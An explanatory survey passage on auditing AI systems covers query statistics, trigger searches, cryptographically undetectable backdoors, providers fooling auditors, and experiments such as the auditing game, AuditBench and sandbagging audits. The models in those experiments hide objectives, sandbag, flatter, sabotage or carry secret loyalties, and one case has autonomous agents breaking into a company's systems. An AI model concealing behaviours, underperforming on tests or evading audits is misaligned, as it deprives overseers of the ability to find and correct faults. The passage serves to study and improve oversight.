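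She still cannot prove which version answered her. A version label in the reply is the company's own claim, and the same label may cover different system prompts or search settings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an observed behaviour to the exact model, settings, retrieved material and surrounding software that produced it. A company could attach a digitally signed record of this kind to every reply. The signature would prevent the company from later denying that it issued the record, though it would not guarantee that the record was true.

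The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and some of these logs could help reconstruct what happened. But the Act does not define model version attestation, and companies keep the logs unless an authority or a court obtains them. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's imaginary case of a financial assistant, a regulator has only transcripts and reported version labels. She can show that the service gave harmful advice, but she later learns that the provider has already updated the model, so she can no longer test the system that gave it.

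## What queries can and cannot prove in principle

Willison's recording of Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's posts proves that the service did so at least once, but a thousand recordings without such a search would not have proved that it never did. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about audits in general. An auditor has to witness misconduct to prove it, while proving its absence would mean trying every possible input, which nobody can do with a chatbot that accepts pages of text. Queries can therefore answer the sixth question, whether an investigator can rule out a hidden behaviour, only by finding the behaviour. Answers that don't show the behaviour can still put an upper bound on how common it is, which is part of the fifth question.

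### How many queries are enough

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a share p of the questions people ask it. One random question misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so n independent questions all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

An investigator who wants a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once needs this number to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

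n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If p is 1 in 1,000, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so she needs 2,995 questions. For a 99% chance she needs 4,603. The first sighting takes 1,000 questions on average, but if she sends only 1,000, she has a 37% chance of seeing nothing.

Now suppose she has sent n questions and seen nothing. She can exclude any value of p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value she can't exclude solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so

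p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 answers without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. Even if all 200 pairs of applications in the lender example had received matching decisions, the contact list could still be changing 1.5% of decisions, which would affect 1,500 people a year at a lender with 100,000 annual applicants.

These figures assume that the investigator draws her questions independently, in the same proportions as real users ask them, and that the service doesn't change during the test. Sending one question 300 times measures how the service answers that question but reveals little about how it answers others. She also has to recognise the behaviour when it occurs. If her grader notices only 90% of the dangerous answers, the rate she can see is 0.9p, and she needs 3,328 questions instead of 2,995.

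### Why random queries miss triggers

Imagine that a developer has trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains one particular sequence of four words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000⁴ = 10¹⁶ such sequences. An investigator who sends a million random ones has a chance of

10⁶ / 10¹⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in ten billion, of hitting the trigger. Longer prompts help only a little. A prompt of 1,000 words contains 997 four-word sequences, so a million of these prompts would raise her chance to about one in ten million. If she tested 1,000 sequences a second and never repeated one, she would need about 300,000 years to have a 95% chance of success.

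The 3/n rule is still correct here, but it only limits how often random sequences set off the behaviour. After a million random queries without seeing the behaviour, the auditor can say that fewer than about 3 in a million random sequences set it off. Someone who knows the trigger can still set it off every time.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, writes ε for the share of test inputs that contain a trigger and δ for the share in real use. With m random test queries, the average error of any estimate of the real risk is, in the worst case, at least

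(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ,

where L is how much more harm the model does when triggered, on a scale from 0 to 1. If L is 1, and a trigger appears in 20% of real use but only one in a million test inputs, the error after 1,000 queries is at least 5 percentage points. Sending 10,000 queries hardly reduces this minimum. Nobody has to have planted the trigger for this to happen. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose testers rarely took it out in snow, and whose owner lives where it snows all the time.

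The calculation with four words assumes that only one sequence works and that getting only some of the words right doesn't change the answer. If the answers changed slightly whenever one word was right, the investigator could find the words one at a time, in at most 40,000 queries. Srivastava also considers testers who use earlier answers to choose each query. If the triggers are scattered at random and give no such clues, even these testers have a probability of at most mε of finding one in m queries.

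Knowing something about the trigger can make the search feasible. If the investigator has reason to think the four words are surnames from a list of 20 politicians, she can try all 160,000 possible sequences. The hint might come from a leaked document or a user's complaint, such as the public review of DiffAI. The hint has to be the right one, though. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that simple black-box techniques never exposed models that secretly favoured a politician until the auditors knew which politician, and then succeeded in at most 17% of attempts.

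### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone who knows a secret key control a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical query-based test, including tests that nobody has invented yet.

Their theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that a computer can calculate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse. Under this assumption, for every procedure that trains a classifier, a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored version of the resulting classifier that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the original by sending queries. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Without the backdoor's key, it is infeasible to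 find even one input on which the two versions differ.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays another company to train its loan classifier. The company could then sell applicants a service that gets any loan approved by changing a few of the least significant digits in the requested amount. The bank would find nothing wrong in its own accuracy tests.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them, so an auditor can't reasonably hope that the assumption is false. The theorem shows that an undetectable backdoor is possible, not that any company has planted one. It also concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so applying it to a chatbot takes a further argument.

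A second theorem covers auditors who also have the weights and training data. It relies on a stronger assumption, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and it applies only to particular ways of training simple networks. It therefore doesn't show that access to a large language model's weights is useless.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives some reason for optimism about auditors who have the weights. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor only by adding examples to the training data, labelled according to whether they contain the trigger. Since the model learned the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training procedure. But an outsider who can only send queries has neither the weights nor, usually, any examples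 of the trigger. Kaneko's result also concerns reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

A company that can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to each input and averages the results, which works if the noise is larger than the changes that activate the backdoor. Only the model's operator can apply this method to every customer's request.

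### The same answers from different causes

Suppose a lender refuses most applicants over 60. Its software may contain a rule about age, or a rule against lending to people who receive a pension. An investigator can tell these apart by applying as a 62-year-old without a pension and as a 50-year-old with one. But if two mechanisms give the same decision on every application that the form accepts, no number of queries can tell them apart.

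Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a neural network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same output for every input but no longer changes when someone trains it further by gradient descent, the usual training method. A regulator who ordered a company to retrain a faulty model would want to know whether it had been rebuilt this way, but she could not find out even from a complete list of its inputs and outputs.

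In practice, investigators usually go wrong much earlier, by stopping at the first explanation that fits, as ProPublica's reporters did with the Obama campaign's emails. Queries that varied age and donation history separately could have corrected the mistake if the reporters had been able to send them.

Intent is even harder to prove with queries. The lender may have chosen to exclude older people, or its model may be reproducing the decisions of former loan officers, and the refusals would look the same. An investigator needs documents, testimony or code as explicit as Volkswagen's to establish what people at the company knew and wanted, but she doesn't always need to prove intent. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80 percent rule, a selection rate for one group below 80% of another group's rate is a sign of discrimination, whatever caused it.

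### The bouncer problem

A lender could explain each loan refusal, but *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) shows why an applicant can't rely on the explanation. The paper compares a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it is because of their shoes.

Software can automatically produce a false explanation for a decision. It makes the real decision using a forbidden feature, then constructs a harmless rule that gives the same result for that applicant and presents that rule as the explanation. Such rules are easy to find, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules that ignore the forbidden features give the required answer for any one person. Someone who has only one decision and its explanation therefore can't tell that the explanation is false.

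If a bouncer turns someone away and blames their shoes, two people may be able to show that the explanation is false. If the bouncer lets in somebody else with the same shoes, the shoes were not the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs an "incoherent pair" if they agree on every permitted feature but get opposite decisions. In their model, one such pair proves that the service used a forbidden feature. If a service's answers vary at random, the investigator would first have to repeat both requests to check that the difference is stable.

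To see how hard these pairs are to find, they trained 30 small neural networks on data about 1,000 German bank customers and swapped four features (employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner) between real profiles. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases. By the formula above, a tester would need 107 pairs for a 99% chance of finding at least one change. The paper gives 160, which is the number for a 99.9% chance. Swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27% of decisions, which raises the number for 99% to 1,704. A provider that limits each user's requests could make it difficult to test this many pairs. A tester who finds no incoherent pair still hasn't proved that the explanations are honest.

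### When the provider recognises the auditor

All of these calculations assume that the service treats the investigator like any other user. Regulators often have to announce an audit in advance, which gives the company time to prepare. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts in its public advert library, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw a cleaner library without Meta having to check all its advertisers.

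A company may need to change very few answers to hide a disparity from an auditor. Suppose an auditor submits 400 loan applications, 200 from each of two groups, and compares the approval rates. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point, so the lender can hide a gap of one point by changing two answers.

The auditor can include k applications whose true answers she already knows. If the lender has changed m of n answers and can't recognise these checks, the chance that at least one exposes it is about

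1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ.

If the provider changes two of 400 answers and the auditor checks 20, the chance that she checks a changed answer is only about 10%. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose having the provider answer a much larger set of applications. The auditor then uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method, to collect only the answers she wants without revealing which they are. Because the provider doesn't know which answers count, it has to falsify many more to be confident of passing, which makes it more likely to alter one she checks. This method needs the company's cooperation, which a regulator could require but a journalist could not.

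An auditor's prior knowledge can also help, if it stays secret. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor has a set of cases with known correct answers and suspects manipulation if the provider gets too many wrong. A provider that knows how the auditor will judge its answers can always choose ones that look both fair and plausible. Otherwise, answers altered to look fair may contain enough mistakes to reveal the manipulation. But in three of the paper's four experiments, a provider could hide some unfairness from an auditor with up to 5,000 cases. The exception was a model that judged whether celebrities were smiling in photographs. This task is easy enough that unaltered answers contain few mistakes, which makes the extra mistakes in altered answers easier to detect.

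Auditors can check a company more directly using data from the service that ordinary people use. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) consider a company that gives auditors a special API. An auditor who sees only this API can't detect any manipulation that makes the results look fair, so the paper proposes comparing it with the public interface. The researchers simulated a model that predicted whether people had high incomes and gave far fewer positive results to women than to men. To pass the 80 percent rule, the company had to reverse 32% of women's negative results on the auditor's API. With 127 comparisons, the auditor had a 70% chance of detecting this, although she had to guess people's gender from their first names.

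A company's API and consumer interface can differ without any deception. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found that chatbots' APIs and consumer interfaces displayed different sources. An auditor has to know how much an honest company's two services differ before she can call a larger difference suspicious, and she must not take that figure from the company she is auditing. The comparison also fails if the company recognises her on the consumer interface. Conversations that users donate afterwards are safer, because the chatbot gave its answers before anyone had chosen the conversations for an audit.

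Even an honest audit describes only the model that the company was running at the time. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how unfair a company could make its model afterwards while still giving the same answers to every case the auditor checked. If N is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap between two groups, B the number of cases checked, and s the size of the larger group, the gap can grow by at least

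(N − B)/s.

Take 10,000 applicants in two equal groups, with half of each group approved. The company could widen the gap in approval rates from zero to 100 percentage points by reversing the 2,500 refusals in one group and the 2,500 approvals in the other. If the auditor checks 1,000 of these 5,000 cases, the gap can still grow by (5,000 − 1,000)/5,000, or 80 percentage points. This assumes a model flexible enough to memorise the checked cases, and the models that Verma and colleagues tested could not deviate as far as the theory allows. It also assumes that the auditor never checks new cases. If she returned with 100 new applications chosen at random, and the company didn't recognise her, she would almost certainly notice an 80-point gap.

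## Experiments that compare levels of access

Researchers cannot properly score an audit of a commercial model, because nobody outside the company knows what the auditor missed. They therefore build test models with a known fault, give auditors different levels of access, and count how often the auditors find the fault. These experiments mostly concern the fifth of the six questions, how the model tends to behave. They also show how close auditors come to answering the sixth, whether an investigator can rule out a hidden behaviour.

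### The auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues described an "auditing game" in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. Four teams of researchers who did not know the objective then tried to find it.

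*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The team that failed had only API access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts that team's failure with the success of a team that had the model's weights and training data.

One failure by one team is weak evidence about API access in general. If access made no difference and exactly one of four equally good teams was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the API team. Teams also differ in skill. A team with both the weights and the training data has two advantages over an API team, so comparing them cannot show which advantage mattered.

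The same people cannot play the game again, because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes using AI agents instead, which can play it many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it had fixed on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and for searching its training data were key to winning.

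This makes it more likely that the API team failed for lack of access, and suggests that the training data mattered as well as the weights. But the researchers had developed their agents on the same game they used to test them, and the agents sometimes struggled in ways a person would not. A single agent with all these tools failed 87% of the time, which is another reason not to conclude much from one failed audit.

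### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues compared the value of internal access with that of more answers from the model and more computing power, both of which an auditor may find easier to get. Their auditors were probes, small neural networks trained to reach a verdict from the information available to the auditor. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answer and then the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

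P(ℓ, n, p) is the best result achievable with access level ℓ, n queries and a probe of p parameters. Two of these resources can replace each other wherever different combinations of them give the same P. The researchers looked for such combinations in three audit tasks.

In one task, the probe had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

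Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|,

where f(x) is the prediction for person x and A is the person's group. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. Larger probes reduced the average error in the estimate by 0.02 to 0.10. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

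The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the answers already contain what the auditor needs. Suppose she submits m applications from each group and the lender approves about half of each. The standard error of her estimate, which is its typical distance from the true gap, is

√(0.25/m + 0.25/m) = √(1/(2m)).

With 50 applications per group, this is 10 percentage points. With 5,000, it is 1 point.

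The results were very different when the probe had to detect manipulated answers. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes replies to a query with the model's response to a different input. They measured success by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains information about which input the model received.

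Outsiders may still be able to catch a developer who falsifies answers, despite the result of 0.50. The probe judged one response at a time, but an investigator can compare a company's special API for auditors with its public service, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues did in their simulation. Internal access is also vulnerable, because a dishonest developer could falsify the hidden layers too, although Goyal and colleagues argue that this is harder than changing a single answer. They did not test access to the weights, which would let an auditor run each query herself and compare the results. She would then have to establish that the company's customers were getting the same model.

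The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The system prompt told the model either to say truthfully whether a statement was true or to deceive the user about it. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the system prompt. The average AUROC depended on the auditor's level of access and on the number of labelled conversations (transcripts) available to the auditor.

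| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for the missing layer. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035. A probe that saw only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. On Mistral's model, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. Because results differed between models, a rule based on one might require too much or too little access to another.

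More queries can replace internal access when the answers contain at least weak evidence of what the auditor is looking for, because weak evidence accumulates over many answers. Some of the lies left such evidence in the text, but a single manipulated prediction left none, so extra queries did not help until the probe had access to other information.

The high scores for lie detection would probably be lower in a real audit. Goyal and colleagues took the probes that had the most access and data and tested them on kinds of lies absent from their training. The average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the probes did no better than guessing on two of the models, and more access to the model made the results slightly worse. The probes may have partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive. An auditor of a commercial chatbot would seldom have thousands of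 its replies that she already knew to be lies, so she would usually have to rely on a probe trained on other data.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench is a much larger test than the auditing game. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours when asked.

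The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write system prompts and hold conversations with the model, and in most tests it had one additional tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 attempts per set.

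With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best three tools were all black-box:

| Tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Makes the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Fixes the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |

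These figures are for versions of the tools in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three tools gave 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than conversation. In two thirds of the attempts that offered the plain version of text completion, the agent never used it. A comparison of tools therefore partly measures how well the auditor uses them.

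The five tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against disclosure. One tool, which altered activity to make the model more honest, often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. On the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat conversation by more than 2.1 points.

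One behaviour resembled the triggers in the last section. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. Random questions would seldom include such a claim. The agent rarely found the behaviour through conversation, and none of the internal tools helped. With user sampling, the model wrote messages from imaginary users who mentioned working at Anthropic, because its training had contained such users. The agent then tested how the model treated different users and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

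Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three families of models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying knowing it. Prefilling techniques found the secret best in every setting. Tools that examined the models' internal activity also helped, but less.

Neither result shows that a journalist with an ordinary account could have done as well. Cywiński and colleagues call a technique black-box if it only requires sending text and reading what the model produces, but acknowledge that some of their techniques go beyond standard API access. A chatbot's website normally doesn't let customers write the start of the model's reply or have the model continue their own messages. The journalist's results would probably be closer to the 35.5% for conversation, and even the agent limited to conversation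 could write the system prompt, which the operator writes on a commercial chatbot.

Some hidden behaviours are also narrower than most of those in AuditBench, such as the secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits mostly failed to detect.

### Models with a short list of inputs

Queries work much better on a model that takes a fixed set of inputs. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, and planted a known relationship in some of the networks. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a calculator that contained either the network's weights or only a function that returned the network's predictions. GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, including the 12 that used only predictions.

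Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated their risk. GPT-6 Astra identified this group in all three attempts with the weights and all three without them. The only task that required the weights was repairing the network. The repairs corrected most of the error for these women, but also changed the predictions for other patients.

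In a second study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) used data from a real trial of stroke patients. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 models, and GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times by querying it. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. One flaw, which reversed the effect of being unconscious on arrival, changed the prediction for only 1% of patients, but GPT-6 Astra found it every time.

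The auditor could find that flaw by submitting imaginary patients who were unconscious, because the model had only 25 inputs and the auditor knew what each one meant. Submitting random patients would have been slower. An investigator could test a lender's application form the same way, changing one box at a time, but not the lender's chatbot, because there is no list of everything a customer might type.

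The task was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for those three kinds found all 24 flaws.

### False alarms

A fair test also has to include models without a planted fault, because an auditor that reports a problem in every model will never miss a faulty one. Liu and Yang included eight. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of these models. Across all 32 models, 60% of the reported problems that a program could check failed a test the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of these were real irregularities too small to pass, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model at all.

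*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave human auditors a harder version of this problem. A model sandbags when it performs below its real ability on a test, which could make it look less dangerous than it is. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic took part. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, that could mislead an auditor.

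A second team had 160 person-hours to find the two sandbagging models among five. It could question the models and examine their internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagging model and labelling all three harmless ones as sandbaggers. The researchers then gave the team another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. The team found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by labelling them all as sandbaggers.

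This result also comes from a single team, and Taylor and colleagues warn that they cannot estimate detection rates from it. It does show that looking inside a model can fail as badly as questioning it. The internal signals correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but the harmless models' odd habits also triggered them, and the team did not know which signals to trust.

Auditors have done better with models that don't try to hide their behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an AI agent identified three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not trained to hide it, and accused neither of two harmless models.

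### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because, as the last section explained, queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. With internal access, an auditor can use gradients to search for harmful inputs, and can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to check whether it still has a dangerous ability that its developer tried to remove. Casper and colleagues add that a list of bad answers gives a company little idea of how to fix the cause.

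The experiments give little support to their argument for more access when the auditor wants to measure something that shows in the model's ordinary answers. To find a fairness gap, or a flaw in a model with 25 inputs, she gains more from extra queries and better analysis than from seeing the model's internals. The argument is stronger when she suspects the company of falsifying its answers, because Goyal and colleagues' probes for this did no better than guessing until they used more than the model's prediction.

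The experiments support Casper and colleagues' criticism of black-box audits as a way to rule out hidden behaviour, but they give little reason to trust white-box audits for this either. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the agent usually failed with black-box and white-box tools alike. Goldwasser and colleagues had already proved that some backdoors escape every practical test based on queries. No experiment here comes close to showing that an auditor with access to the weights can certify that a large language model has no hidden behaviour.

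AuditBench also did not test whether greater access helps auditors find the cause of a problem, which is one of the main advantages Casper and colleagues claim for it. The agent only had to name the behaviour. A regulator who wants to know whether a bias came from the training data or the system prompt needs a different kind of evidence. In the auditing game, the tool for searching the training data helped the agents, which supports Casper and colleagues' case for access to material outside the model.

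Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the necessary minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the system under audit. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that such access is not sufficient. Auditors do not always get even this minimum. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues recount that the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved.

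### Test models and deployed products

Most of the language models in these experiments have a single fault that researchers planted with a short period of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues think these faults may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually, because such training changes a small part of the model in a way that auditors may be able to read. Taylor and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. The sandbagging models in their study were built by people trying to defeat the auditors, and a model that acquires the same behavior by accident may be easier to catch. Both teams based their main results on Llama 3.3 70B.

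A deployed product also includes a system prompt, filters and perhaps a router, any of which may change during an audit. In the experiments, the models stayed the same, and no company limited the auditors' queries or closed their accounts. A newer model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

The biggest difference between AuditBench and an audit of commercial products may be that every model the AuditBench agent investigated had a hidden behaviour. The agent could make ten guesses, with no penalty if nine were wrong. Suppose instead that 10 of 1,000 commercial products have a hidden behaviour, and that an auditor detects 58% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. She would flag about 6 products correctly and 50 wrongly.

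## Legal risk, company rules and cost

The auditors in these experiments had permission to test the models. An outsider who investigates a commercial product usually doesn't, and different laws apply to each stage of her work. When the analyst in the lender example decompiles the app, she copies a copyrighted program and may have to get past a digital lock. When she sends test applications to the lender's server, she has to consider computer misuse law and the lender's terms of service. When she publishes, the lender could sue her for revealing trade secrets or for defamation.

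### Decompiling an app

Decompiling a program involves copying it, which normally requires the copyright owner's consent. American courts have treated this copying as fair use, a lawful exception, when a person had a legitimate reason and no other way to reach the parts of a program that copyright does not protect. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), for example, Accolade had taken apart Sega's code to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console. But a licence can remove this freedom. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court enforced a ban on reverse engineering in the licence that came with the software.

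The Library of Congress summarises section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act as a ban on circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Encryption on an app's files may be such a measure, and the ban can apply even if the person then uses the code lawfully. The Librarian of Congress therefore adopts temporary exemptions every three years, on the Copyright Office's advice. The purposes listed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) include good-faith security research and repairing farm vehicles. An analyst looking for hidden tracking can often describe her work as security research, but this is harder if she is investigating whether an app rates workers unfairly.

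Regulators have sometimes opposed giving outsiders access to software. In July 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency opposed a copyright exemption for car software because it feared that owners would tamper with their emission controls. Two months later, it accused Volkswagen of selling cars with software that made emission controls less effective outside of tests.

The European Union's Software Directive (2009) restricts decompiling a program more than observing it as it runs. Anyone entitled to use a program may observe, study and test it while running it, and a licence cannot take this right away. Without the owner's consent, the main purpose for which they may decompile it is to make another program work with it, and they may not use what they learn for other purposes. In *Top System* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice added that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct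 errors. An accountability investigation has neither purpose, so in the EU recording an app's traffic is on firmer legal ground than decompiling the app, unless the investigator has to alter the app to get around certificate pinning.

### Querying a service

The main American law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Christian Sandvig, first author of the 2014 paper on auditing algorithms, and other researchers sued the government in 2016. Some of them wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to test for discrimination, which the sites' terms prohibited. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district judge concluded that breaking such terms was not in itself a crime under the Act, and dismissed the case because the Act did not criminalise the planned research.

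In 2021, the US Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States*. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court held that people exceed authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are entitled to obtain. It did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can.

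In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing for, investigating or correcting security flaws in a way designed to avoid harm, so it does not clearly cover a test for bias. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing under the Act.

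An investigator who puts ordinary questions to a chatbot from her own account is unlikely to commit a federal crime. She takes a much greater risk if she finds a password in decompiled code and uses it. In January 2024, a German court fined an IT contractor 3,000 euros for doing this. He was investigating a fault for a client when he found a database password in a program, and the database turned out to hold details of about 700,000 shoppers. Human Rights Watch avoided this risk in its Xinjiang investigation by never connecting to the police platform's servers.

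Submitting invented loan applications also carries a legal risk, because lying to a federally insured bank to influence a lending decision is a crime in the United States. People who test lenders for discrimination usually enquire about loans without applying, and the analyst could do the same with the lender's AI assistant.

Companies can stop most tests without going to court. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts from volunteers' browsers. OpenAI's 2024 terms banned users from reverse engineering its models, extracting answers automatically, or getting around rate limits and safety measures. Read literally, these terms prohibit many of the tests researchers use to study a remote model. A company can also sue for breach of contract. The data firm hiQ persuaded a federal appeals court in 2022 that collecting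 public LinkedIn profiles was probably not computer misuse, but a lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

### The exemption for AI research

Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 to study bias in generative AI. Supporters, including the security company HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, wanted the exemption to cover broader "trustworthiness" research, such as tests for sexual images or copyright infringement. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) lists obstacles that researchers had met, including blocked prompts, rate limits on accounts and restricted outputs.

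The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the exemption. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, agreed that the research was important but found that it did not appear to involve section 1201. The Register concluded, as opponents had argued, that the obstacles were the companies' terms of service and their power to enforce them on their own platforms, which no exemption could change. Two bodies that license copy protection for discs also feared that the exemption would reach Blu-ray players with AI features. The Justice Department's computer crime section, however, wrote to stress the value of such research, and according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research.

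The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that the refusal helped researchers in one way. If testing a chatbot doesn't involve section 1201, a company has a weaker case for suing a tester under that section. But the Register's view doesn't bind courts, and it doesn't protect testers from having their accounts closed.

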